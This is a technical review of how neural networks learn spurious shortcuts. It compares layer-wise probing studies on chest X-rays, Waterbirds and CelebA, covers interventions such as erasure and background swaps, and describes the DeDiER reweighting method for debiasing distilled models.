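Shortcuts don't always appear in the early layers, and the backdoor that Kaya and colleagues examined is not the only exception. The depth at which a shortcut becomes visible depends on what it looks like, the network's architecture and what the experimenter measures. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted shortcuts in data and compared networks trained with and without them.

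### Noise and squares in chest X-rays

Boland and colleagues used 2,914 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumothorax, to train ResNet-18 networks to detect the condition. One network was trained on the original images, and the others on the same images with an added shortcut that always matched the diagnosis. The shortcut was faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, or one whose position varied. The noise imitates traces left by a scanner, and the squares imitate hospital tags and medical devices.

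After training, they froze each network, fitted linear probes at successive depths and measured how confident the probes were on a set of test images:

*C* = Σ |*f*(*x*) − 0.5|,

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of disease that the probe assigns to image *x*. For three images with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, *C* is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The sum grows with the number of images, so it allows comparisons only on sets of the same size. Like the margin, it ignores the true label.

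With the noise, the probes were far more confident than those in the clean network from the earliest layers on, whereas with the squares a large difference appeared only in later layers. Boland and colleagues suggest that this is because noise consists of low-level features that need little processing, while a square takes more processing to detect. They saw similar patterns in other datasets and architectures, but all their networks were convolutional.

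The networks relied on the squares about as much as on the noise, even though the squares appeared in later layers. On test images where the shortcut was equally common in both classes, the researchers compared the share of ill patients that the network detected when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis and when it didn't. The difference was 1.000 for the noise, 1.000 for the fixed square and 0.991 for the moving one, so the networks detected practically every ill patient whose X-ray had the expected shortcut value and practically none of the others. The clean network's differences on the same three test sets were 0.131, 0.020 and 0.015. Someone who looked only at the earliest layers would have noticed the noise but probably missed both squares.

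When the shortcut matched the diagnosis in only 75% of the training images, the differences were 0.445 for noise, 0.387 for the fixed square and 0.201 for the moving square. In this setting, the network relied least on the shortcut that was hardest to pick out. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) had earlier used prediction depth to locate shortcuts in medical networks. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and the network's reliance on it.

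The probes' averaging may cause some of the delay for the squares. If a square covers 1% of the picture, an early layer responds to it at roughly 1% of positions, so averaging makes that response about a hundred times weaker. Noise affects every position, so averaging preserves its effect. In later layers, each position draws on a larger part of the picture, so the square influences more positions. Less dilution may explain why the white patch in Murali and colleagues' images of Japanese characters showed up almost from the first layer, though it was also small and local. Their probes must have kept some information about the patch's position. Their images were also much smaller than the X-rays, so a patch could fill more of the picture.

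The method needs a clean network for comparison, because early probes can also be confident when the task is easy. Someone with a real dataset and an unknown shortcut has no clean version of the data to train on. The experiment therefore helps researchers decide where to look, but they can't use it to test every network.

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) describes an experiment with synthetic brain scans whose disease effects and biases the researchers knew exactly. It reports that a convolutional network encoded the biases throughout its layers. When several biases were present, changes in brightness influenced shortcut learning more than changes in the shape of the brain.

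### Training some blocks without the shortcut

Probes show what a layer contains. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, developed a way to measure how much damage results from letting particular layers train on biased data. They first tried it on convolutional networks, adding small patches to photographs. The patch affected deeper layers more when it appeared on every image of a class rather than only some, and when it marked a single class. So even when a shortcut looks the same, its depth in the network depends partly on how it is distributed over the data.

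They later applied the method to three kinds of shortcut: a handwritten digit watermarked onto CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. They divided each network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, with the final classification layer as block 5. For every combination, they trained one network on clean data and another on data with the shortcut. The network trained with the shortcut makes more errors on clean test images, and they built hybrids of the two networks to attribute these added errors to blocks.

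One measure, called spurious-feature encoding, uses a hybrid in which some blocks come from the clean network while the others train on skewed data:

encoding = (skewed error − hybrid error) / (skewed error − clean error).

It is the share of the added error that disappears when those blocks have never been trained on the shortcut. The other measure, core-feature forgetting, reverses the roles. The chosen blocks come from the skewed network and the others train on clean data:

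forgetting = (hybrid error − clean error) / (skewed error − clean error).

This is the share of the added error that remains even though the rest of the network has trained on clean data. Both measures reach 100% when the chosen set includes all the blocks, so they are two ways of dividing the same error across the network and shouldn't be added together.

A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds shows how this works. The researchers started from weights pretrained on other photographs. The clean network misclassified 2.1% of the clean test images and the skewed one 18.2%, so the shortcut added 16.1 percentage points. The published shares imply roughly the following error rates as the chosen set grows from the input upwards:

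| Chosen blocks | Chosen blocks clean, rest trained on skewed data | Chosen blocks skewed, rest trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| 0 | 17.1% | 2.2% |
| 0–1 | 15.2% | 2.4% |
| 0–2 | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| 0–3 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 0–4 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 18.2% |

In the middle column, the error falls gradually. Making blocks 0 to 3 clean removes 10.4 of the 16.1 points, or about 65%, and block 4 accounts for nearly all the rest. The last layer contributes almost nothing. If it receives clean features, it does well even when it trains on skewed data.

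The right-hand column changes little until the end. A network whose first four blocks come from the skewed network still has an error of only 2.9% if the remaining blocks train on clean data. The error rises to 7.5% when block 4 also comes from the skewed network and to 18.2% when the last layer does too, so 67% of the forgetting happens in the last layer. Across the three datasets and four pretrained architectures, with a common skew and the same optimiser, that share ranged from 67% to 88%. "Forgetting" is slightly misleading, because most of the information about the core feature survives up to the last layer, which then gives it too little weight.

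### Results by shortcut and architecture

The networks were three convolutional ones (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches in every block. The table shows how much of the encoding took place in the first three of the six blocks:

| Network | Watermark (CIFAR-10) | Background (Waterbirds) | Gender (CelebA) |
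|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

Every network encoded the watermark earlier than gender. On CelebA, block 4 accounted for 59–65% of the gender encoding in all four networks. This order is plausible because a network must combine many details of a face to recognise gender, while a watermark is a simple shape. But even the watermark was not an early-layer shortcut in the convolutional networks, where block 3 contributed most to encoding it (46% in ResNet-18 and 72% in VGG-11). In the transformer, blocks 1 and 2 contributed most.

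Dataset explained 46% of the variance in where encoding happened, and architecture explained 26%. Together they explained 84%, which presumably includes their interaction. The shortcut's frequency explained less than 1%. For forgetting, the optimiser and the shortcut's frequency mattered most.

Pretraining also affects where a network encodes the shortcut. When the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from random weights, block 0 accounted for 17% of the encoding instead of 7%. For the transformer on watermarked photographs, block 0's share rose from 1% to 24% without pretraining, and it reached 75% on a weaker version of the watermark dataset. The convolutional networks, in contrast, encoded the watermark somewhat later without pretraining. A rule about layers derived from one network may therefore fail on another, even with the same shortcut.

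No single block was fully responsible for a shortcut. The researchers also trained one block at a time on clean data and the other five on skewed data. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, this removed at most about 12% of the added error, although block 4 had accounted for 65% when the blocks before it were clean too. Evidently the other blocks can make up for one that hasn't learned the shortcut. Cleaning a single block had a larger effect in other cases, removing as much as 78% of the added error for block 3 of ConvNeXt-T on Waterbirds.

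In one case, using a clean block 4 in the skewed VGG-11 raised its error rate on clean CelebA test images from 21.3% to 32.5%. The researchers tentatively suggest that the clean block carries the shortcut poorly, so the surrounding layers mix the shortcut with the core feature to get it through, which corrupts the core feature. The hybrid could still use the shortcut, since it misclassified only 0.5% of test images when the shortcut always agreed with the label.

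To test whether these measurements could inform training, the researchers retrained networks with a different learning rate or weight decay in one or two blocks, or with all blocks but one frozen after a short initial phase. Encoding and forgetting helped predict which learning-rate changes and which choices of frozen blocks reduced the damage, but not the effect of weight decay. The regressions explained 36% of the variance for higher learning rates, 54% for lower learning rates, 32% for freezing, and 7% or less for weight decay.

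### Why early readouts still work best early

These results seem to contradict the work on early readouts. Tiwari and colleagues found that the earliest readouts improved worst-group accuracy the most, and their diagnostic showed the same pattern on CelebA as on Waterbirds. Yet most of the encoding on CelebA happens late. In their image experiments, they could attach a readout only after the first, second or third stage of a ResNet-18. If the six blocks follow the usual division of this network into an input layer, four stages and a classifier, about 70% of the encoding on CelebA happens after the third stage.

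One study measures readout, which is what a classifier can decode from a layer, while the other measures encoding, which is how much worse the network performs when that layer is trained on skewed data instead of clean data. Suppose an early layer responds to blue areas because its pretrained weights already do so. A probe on that layer can use water to predict "waterbird". But the layer would respond to blue just as well after training on clean data, so replacing it with the clean version changes little and its encoding is close to zero.

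The watermark experiment shows that clean early blocks, which were never trained on the watermark, can still pass the shortcut on. On test images whose watermark always agreed with the label, the clean ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.2% and the skewed one 0.3%. A hybrid with blocks 0 to 2 clean had an error rate of 0.4%, so the later blocks still received enough information to exploit the watermark. With blocks 0 to 4 clean, the error rate returned to 4.2%, so the last layer alone could gain nothing from the watermark. This doesn't prove that a linear probe on block 2 could read the watermark, since the later blocks are nonlinear.

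The earliest readout works best for reweighting, but this is weak evidence about where the shortcut arises, because a readout can also be useful at a depth where the shortcut is not yet fully formed. Tiwari and colleagues judged each readout position by the accuracy of the network they trained with its example weights, and that accuracy depends on which examples receive extra weight. A late readout has better access to the core feature, so it classifies more bias-conflicting examples correctly and gives fewer of them extra weight. On CelebA, an early readout can misclassify most blond men simply because blond people are rare, whether or not the layer represents gender clearly.

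CelebA also reverses the usual assumption that the shortcut is easier to decode than the core feature. The core feature is hair colour, and colour was the easiest feature to decode in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. Gender, the shortcut, is probably harder. An early layer may therefore encode hair colour crudely before it encodes gender well.

### Choosing layers for an unknown shortcut

An early probe is most likely to find shortcuts that change the low-level statistics of much of the image, such as scanner noise, a colour cast or a large uniform background. It is likely to miss small marks, especially if it averages over the image, and anything the network must first recognise, such as a person's gender. A shortcut about as complex as the core feature is also hard to catch, because both may become readable at the same layer.

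Probing the end of every block is safer because nobody knows beforehand which kind of shortcut a dataset contains. This adds little work, since five-fold cross-fitting on five layers requires only 25 linear classifiers.

How each image's prediction changes with depth helps locate a shortcut. A background shortcut should produce confident errors from the first probes on, though these may disappear later. A small mark should produce confident errors only from some middle or late layer on, after low-confidence or correct predictions from the early probes. One can therefore group images by the layer where their confident error first appears and inspect each group separately. If a feature recurs in the group for block 3 but not block 1, the network probably assembles it between those blocks.

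Memorisation affects the later probes most, so they should score images the network has not trained on. A copy of the network saved after one or two epochs has memorised less, but it may not yet have learned a shortcut that forms in the later layers.

Scores from different depths are also hard to compare. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that test whether one concept at a time is decodable from a layer, partly because their scores are not comparable across layers. Margins call for the same caution. The stages of a ResNet-18 output 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so a probe on the last stage has eight times as many inputs as one on the first and can be more confident for that reason alone. Ranking the errors within each layer avoids comparing margins across layers. If a trustworthy clean subset exists, a second network trained on it can provide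 the reference that Boland and colleagues used. It should train on as many images as the first network, because a difference in the amount of data would also affect the margins.

Checking more layers also raises the chance of seeing a pattern that isn't there. Fifty images from each of five layers make 250, and some will share a feature by accident. This makes it more important to check a suspected feature on fresh images, as Murali and colleagues did with chest drains.

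## Does a probe that finds a feature show that the network uses it?

Confident errors by an early probe on bias-conflicting images do not by themselves show that the network relies on the shortcut, meaning that its final output would change if only the shortcut changed. Tiwari and Shenoy come close to drawing this conclusion when they call such errors a "fairly strong, automated indicator" that a model depends on potentially spurious features.

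But the probe is a separate classifier with its own weights and training labels, and the network never uses its predictions. The conclusion therefore needs two more assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the errors reflect something about the network and not only the labels used to fit the probe. The second is that later layers use the information the probe reads.

### The probe can learn the shortcut by itself

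A probe fitted to the Waterbirds training set is trained on the same biased labels as the network, so it will use the background if the activations encode it linearly. This happens whether the network learned to represent backgrounds or the pixels already showed them clearly.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how much the probe's own training data matters. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They then fitted linear probes for the digit to ten fixed representations of the images: the raw pixels, the features of two networks with random weights, and those of seven pretrained networks. The table gives the average results on test images whose texture belonged to a different digit:

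| Texture matches digit in the probe's training data | Probe names the digit | Probe follows the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

The ten representations were the same in every row, so the change must come from the data used to fit the probes. The average in the last row is so low that none of them can have scored above 5%, including the raw pixels and the random networks. Raw pixels can't rely on anything and the random networks had never learned to name digits, but their probes still produced the errors that a shortcut test is meant to detect.

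Park and colleagues say that their experiment measures how easily a shortcut classifier can be fitted to a representation, not how the network that produced it developed. A perfect correlation is also an extreme case. At a correlation of 75%, the probes' predictions still matched the digit slightly more often than the texture, and the study did not test a correlation of 95%, as in Waterbirds.

### Baselines

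A simple check is to fit the same probe, with the same labels and penalty, to the raw pixels and to an untrained copy of the network. If these probes misclassify the same images just as confidently, the errors are not evidence that the network learned the shortcut during training. If the probe on the trained network's early layer makes many more of these confident errors, training has at least made the shortcut easier for a linear probe to detect.

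Such baselines can score nearly as high as the trained network. When Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the model's first layer and 96.3% on a version of the model whose context-processing layers had random weights.

Networks for Waterbirds usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the pretrained network is a useful baseline too. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a pretrained ResNet-50 not trained on Waterbirds and fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer features to predict the bird, using equal numbers of images from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network had also been trained on Waterbirds. They fitted the same kind of classifier for the background in many networks and found that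 training did not consistently change how decodable the background was. Much of what a probe finds in a Waterbirds network was therefore probably there before the network was trained on Waterbirds.

Fitting separate probes for the bird and the background on balanced images is a good control. Neither feature predicts the other in these images, so the bird probe gains nothing by reading the background. If the background is much easier to read than the bird at an early layer, this supports the explanation that the shortcut is the stronger signal there. But the control requires background labels, so experimenters can use it only once someone suspects that the background is a shortcut.

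### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a different problem, which is that a probe may succeed by memorising. In their part-of-speech experiment, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags had no connection to grammar, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

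accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In one study, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the other.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which lets the probe use them as a cue.

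Photographs don't repeat the way words do, but a control task could be adapted to Waterbirds by giving each bird species a random label. A probe that learned these labels well could memorise species, so its success on the real task would be less informative. However, a highly selective probe can still read the background, because control tasks detect excess capacity in the probe and reading a shortcut takes hardly any capacity.

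Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model through prompts, reports 74.5% accuracy on a control task for its method. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a representation may already contain what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word, so the probe is not always responsible for high control accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the network may not use the property even if the representation does encode it.

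### Probes that took shortcuts in diagrams

Clean artificial data does not prevent these problems. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using simple diagrams of coloured nodes joined by arrows. They probed the activations for each image patch for facts such as the colour of node A. In pilot experiments, some probes reached 100% accuracy on certain patches by reporting whatever colour was there, without determining whether the node was A. Other probes exploited the shape or position of a patch.

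Adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right answer was "absent", solved this problem. A probe that only reported the local colour got these diagrams wrong. Likewise, a probe on Waterbirds stops using a cue when its training data includes enough examples where the cue is present but unhelpful.

### The same early layers with different reliance

Last-layer retraining gives the clearest evidence that an early-layer probe's errors can't measure shortcut reliance. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted to the same features, using equal numbers of held-out images from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The network already contained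 the information about the core feature, but its original last layer gave that information too little weight.

Retraining only the last layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged. A probe on an early layer would therefore make the same errors with the same margins before and after retraining, even though the retrained network depends much less on the background. The background also remains just as decodable from the features that feed into the last layer.

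Specialised training may work in largely the same way. Group DRO trains a network to reduce the loss on its worst group. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of each network on balanced data, the figures were 90.0% for Group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Group DRO had evidently improved how the network weighted its features, not the features themselves.

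These results do not show that every network learns the core feature from its task. Kirichenko and colleagues also stacked two pictures and trained a network only on the top one, a handwritten 0 or 1. They then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom picture. Accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom showed another pair of digits and 92.1% for clothing, although the training task required neither distinction. For photographs it was 61.4%. High decodability can thus be a by-product of learning something else. Pretraining also matters. When they trained on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%.

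Better worst-group accuracy also does not prove that the shortcut no longer has any influence. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises this doubt and applies last-layer re-training to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are the shortcut. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly.

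### Changing the shortcut in the input

The most direct test of reliance is to change the shortcut in the image, leave the core feature alone and see whether the output changes. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. They compared worst-group accuracy for networks trained with different correlations between bird and background:

| Training images with matching background | Original test images | Grey background |
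|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The three networks recognised birds about equally well when there was no background to mislead them. The large differences on the original images must therefore come from how much weight each network gave to the background.

In a reversed version of the task, the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. With a 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on images without a bird. So the more complex-looking feature can also mislead a network, and a test that changed only the background would miss this case.

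Comparing existing groups of images gives weaker evidence than editing them. Murali and colleagues found that their network detected collapsed lungs less well in patients without a chest drain, but those patients may also have had milder or less visible disease. Adding or removing the drain in the same X-ray would test whether the drain itself made the difference. Group comparisons are more trustworthy in Waterbirds, because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves.

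Edits require a suspected shortcut that someone can isolate and change, which is harder for a person's gender than for a background. Removing a feature can also create a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in the stacked pictures, a blank top half may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A network that ignored the bottom picture could then still favour one class. Replacing the feature with another natural version avoids the blank area but may leave visible edges. The choice of replacement also affects the result. In a test on nine broad ImageNet classes, a classifier scored 92% on objects against a black background and 86% on objects against randomly chosen backgrounds.

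### Removing the shortcut from the activations

Another approach is to remove the shortcut inside the network and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. Their procedure was:

1. Fit a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Project the activations so that the directions used by this probe are gone.
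3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the cleaned activations on to the rest of the model and measure how well it still predicts words.

For a probe with a single direction, written as a vector *w* of length one, the projection in step 2 replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because deleting anything can do damage. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

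| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, broad classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect where phrases start in BERT's representations, but removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal (about 0.09), although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. They suggest that an earlier part of BERT may have already used the phrase boundaries, so finding no effect at one layer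 doesn't prove that a network never uses a feature.

Erasing a feature can also delete other information. To erase grammatical relations from BERT, the procedure removed 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers gave BERT the true relations back and retrained the word-prediction layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the loss of the relations did not explain the whole drop.

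This is a particular danger with biased data. If a layer represented the bird perfectly and the background not at all, a background probe fitted to the Waterbirds training images could still score 95% by detecting the bird. Erasing the probe's direction would then remove the information about the bird, accuracy would collapse, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network relied on the background. Probes used for erasure should therefore be trained on balanced images.

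Erasure can also remove too little. Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is unreliable. Suppose a layer stores the same fact in two separate numbers and the probe uses the first. After the experimenter deletes that number, a new probe can still read the fact from the second. If later layers use the first number, performance collapses even though the fact is still available. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though they depend on the fact.

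Jiang trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. On two such tasks, deleting a single direction reduced the models' accuracy margin over chance by at most 4.9%, and refitted probes recovered their original scores. Repeated erasure reduced the margin by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The first result alone would have suggested that the models didn't use the information, but the second suggests that they depended on it heavily. Refitting one probe after the deletion is enough to show that the information is still there.

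Even after linear erasure, a later layer may recover the feature through a nonlinear computation that no linear probe can detect. In one of Jiang's runs, the linear probes' accuracy fell to chance, but the model still solved the task.

### Which directions does a probe find?

Recent comparisons suggest that a probe's direction overlaps only partly with the features a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that introduced early readouts), examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

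They then deleted equally large sets of features. Deleting features that appeared on both lists reversed the model's true-or-false answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on the size of the set, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe's direction was better than a random choice, but much of what it read had little effect on the answer.

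How a probe is fitted also affects whether it finds a direction the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes without a penalty on their weights could decode a quantity accurately even though interventions along their directions failed. When the researchers chose a penalty by how well such interventions worked, the directions largely matched what the model used. These directions also lay where the activations varied most, as expected from a penalty on large weights.

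The layer where a probe reads a feature most accurately may not be the layer where the network is most sensitive to losing it. Jiang trained a 12-layer language model to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but deleting its direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. Because the experiment deleted only one direction per layer, it measures how fragile each layer is, not where the model computes nesting depth.

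### Swapping activations between examples

Experimenters can also replace part of the activations for one image with the corresponding part from another, rather than deleting a feature. They have to swap only the part thought to carry the shortcut, such as the positions that cover the background or the directions that encode it. Swapping a whole layer of an ordinary image network is uninformative, because every later layer then computes exactly what it computes for the second image.

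Yoshida and colleagues used a related method, replacing the activations at selected image positions with an average over many images and positions. They selected positions where a probe could read the feature and, as a control, replaced the same number of random positions. For the shape of a node, replacing the selected positions lowered the model's accuracy by 52.0 points more than the control did at the first layer of the language component, by 10.4 points more at a middle layer, and by no more at a late layer. Yet the probes read the shape almost equally well at all three layers. Presumably, by the late layer the model had already copied the relevant information to the positions of the question's words, so the version still readable at the image positions no longer affected the answer.

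The same study shows two limits of the method. Probes could decode the direction of an arrow, but the model answered only 53.9% of questions about it correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so replacing those activations could hardly make the answers worse. For the number of arrows, probes succeeded at every position in most layers, so the chosen positions and the random ones were the same.

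Swapping activations can also produce combinations that no real input would. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which swapping part of the activations changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. This shows that the swapped part can control the output, but not that it normally does. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid unnatural swaps in their hybrid networks by retraining the remaining blocks, but this tests what a different network would have learned.

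### From a probe result to a background swap

A Waterbirds example shows how the input test can determine whether a network uses a feature when the probe does not. The numbers are invented, but their additive form has some support. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

Suppose an early probe looks at a waterbird on land and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.92. Consider three networks with identical early layers, so that the probe's result is the same for all of them. In each, the final log-odds of "waterbird" are the bird's contribution plus the background's. The experimenter cuts out the bird, pastes it onto water and runs the network again:

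| Network | Bird | Land or water | Probability of "waterbird" on land | On water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −0.1 or +0.1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| B | +3 | −2 or +2 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| C | +1 | −2 or +2 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Network A hardly uses the background. Network C relies on it so heavily that the swap reverses its answer. Network B is right both times, but its log-odds change by 4, as much as C's. Counting only reversed answers would miss B's reliance on the background, so the change in log-odds is worth recording along with the predicted class.

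Cutting and pasting may itself affect the output, so the experimenter should also paste the bird onto a different land background. If the output changes about as much as it did with water, the network is responding to the editing or to details of the scene, not to the difference between land and water. A single image is weak evidence, so the experimenter should repeat both swaps with many birds from held-out images and several backgrounds, then average the effect of each swap.

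The swap measures how much the network relies on the background, but not whether it uses the directions that the early probe read. One test is to erase the background information from that layer and repeat the swap. If the difference between land and water backgrounds stays the same, background information must be reaching the output in a form that the erasure missed.

### How much can one ask of a cheap screen?

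Tiwari and Shenoy call the signal an indicator, so it would be unfair to expect it to prove that the network relies on the shortcut. They mainly use it to decide how much weight to give each training example. For that purpose, the method succeeds if the resulting network is more accurate on the bias-conflicting groups, even if the original network didn't rely on the shortcut for every flagged example.

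Early probes can also suggest what to swap or erase in an intervention. Swapping backgrounds makes sense only once somebody suspects the background, and erasing a shortcut requires labels for it. A probe can collect images that share a misleading feature without any prior suspicion or shortcut labels. A false alarm at this stage means some wasted time looking at pictures and perhaps an unnecessary experiment.

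An early-layer probe's errors are less useful for deciding which of two networks is safer to use. Retraining the last layer can turn a network that often follows the background into one that seldom does, without changing any of the probe's errors. Comparing two networks therefore requires testing their final outputs, preferably on images in which the suspected shortcut has been deliberately changed.

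## Can the signal be used to make a network rely less on shortcuts?

Tiwari and colleagues developed early readouts as part of a training method, DeDiER (Debiased Distillation using Early Readouts), which gives extra weight to the training examples that an early readout gets wrong. Other methods use classifiers on inner layers to erase features, correct a network layer by layer, or replace its final output.

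### Giving misclassified examples more weight

DeDiER is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). For images, the student was a ResNet-18 and the teacher a ResNet-50. For text, they were the language models DistilBERT and BERT. The procedure is:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1.
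2. Train the student for one epoch.
3. Train a readout on one of the student's early layers for one epoch, using the task labels.
4. Apply the readout to every training example. If it predicts the true label, set the example's weight to 1. Otherwise, set it to exp(β · margin^α).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

In the general form of the method, each example contributes

(1 − λ) × label loss + λ × weight × matching loss

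to the student's training loss. The label loss measures how far the student's output is from the true label, and the matching loss how far it is from the teacher's probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues set λ to 1, which removes the label loss, so the biased labels affect the student only indirectly. This matters a lot. In plain distillation on Waterbirds, where every weight is 1, worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with λ = 0.5 and 84.9% with λ = 1.

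The constant β sets the largest possible weight. A margin cannot exceed 1, so with β = 4 no weight exceeds e⁴, or about 55. The constant α controls how much the weight depends on the margin. In the early layer of the two-signal model, errors on bias-conflicting examples had a typical margin of 0.84, and errors on bias-aligned examples had one of 0.13. The table gives the weights for these two margins with β = 4, and the worst-group accuracy that Tiwari and colleagues measured on Waterbirds at each setting:

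| α | Weight at margin 0.84 | Weight at margin 0.13 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 50 | 90.3% |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 53 | 37 | 90.3% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 26 | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 14 | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 4 | 89.5% |

At the chosen setting, the weight depends mostly on whether the readout errs and only a little on its confidence. Even an error with a margin of 0.01 gets a weight of 24, while a correct prediction gets 1. Accuracy also shows no clear trend as the weight depends more on confidence. With α = 0.01, the method gives nearly the same weight to every error and does as well as with the chosen value. So there is little evidence that the margin helps the method on Waterbirds. It may matter more on MultiNLI, where the chosen values (α = 0.2 and β = 3) give weights of 18 and 7 for the same two margins.

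### How much does the weighting add?

Tiwari and colleagues compared DeDiER with several other methods on four datasets. One of these, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The closest competitor was DeTT, an earlier distillation method that copies the teacher's last layer onto the student and gives extra weight to the errors of a briefly trained network. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

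| Dataset | Ordinary training | Plain distillation (λ = 1) | DeTT | DeDiER | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 84.9% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 84.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| MultiNLI | 14.1% | 51.0% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 77.7% |

DeDiER had the best result of the distillation methods on every dataset, but its lead over DeTT on CelebA was only 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs. Its average accuracy was also higher than DeTT's on every dataset except CivilComments.

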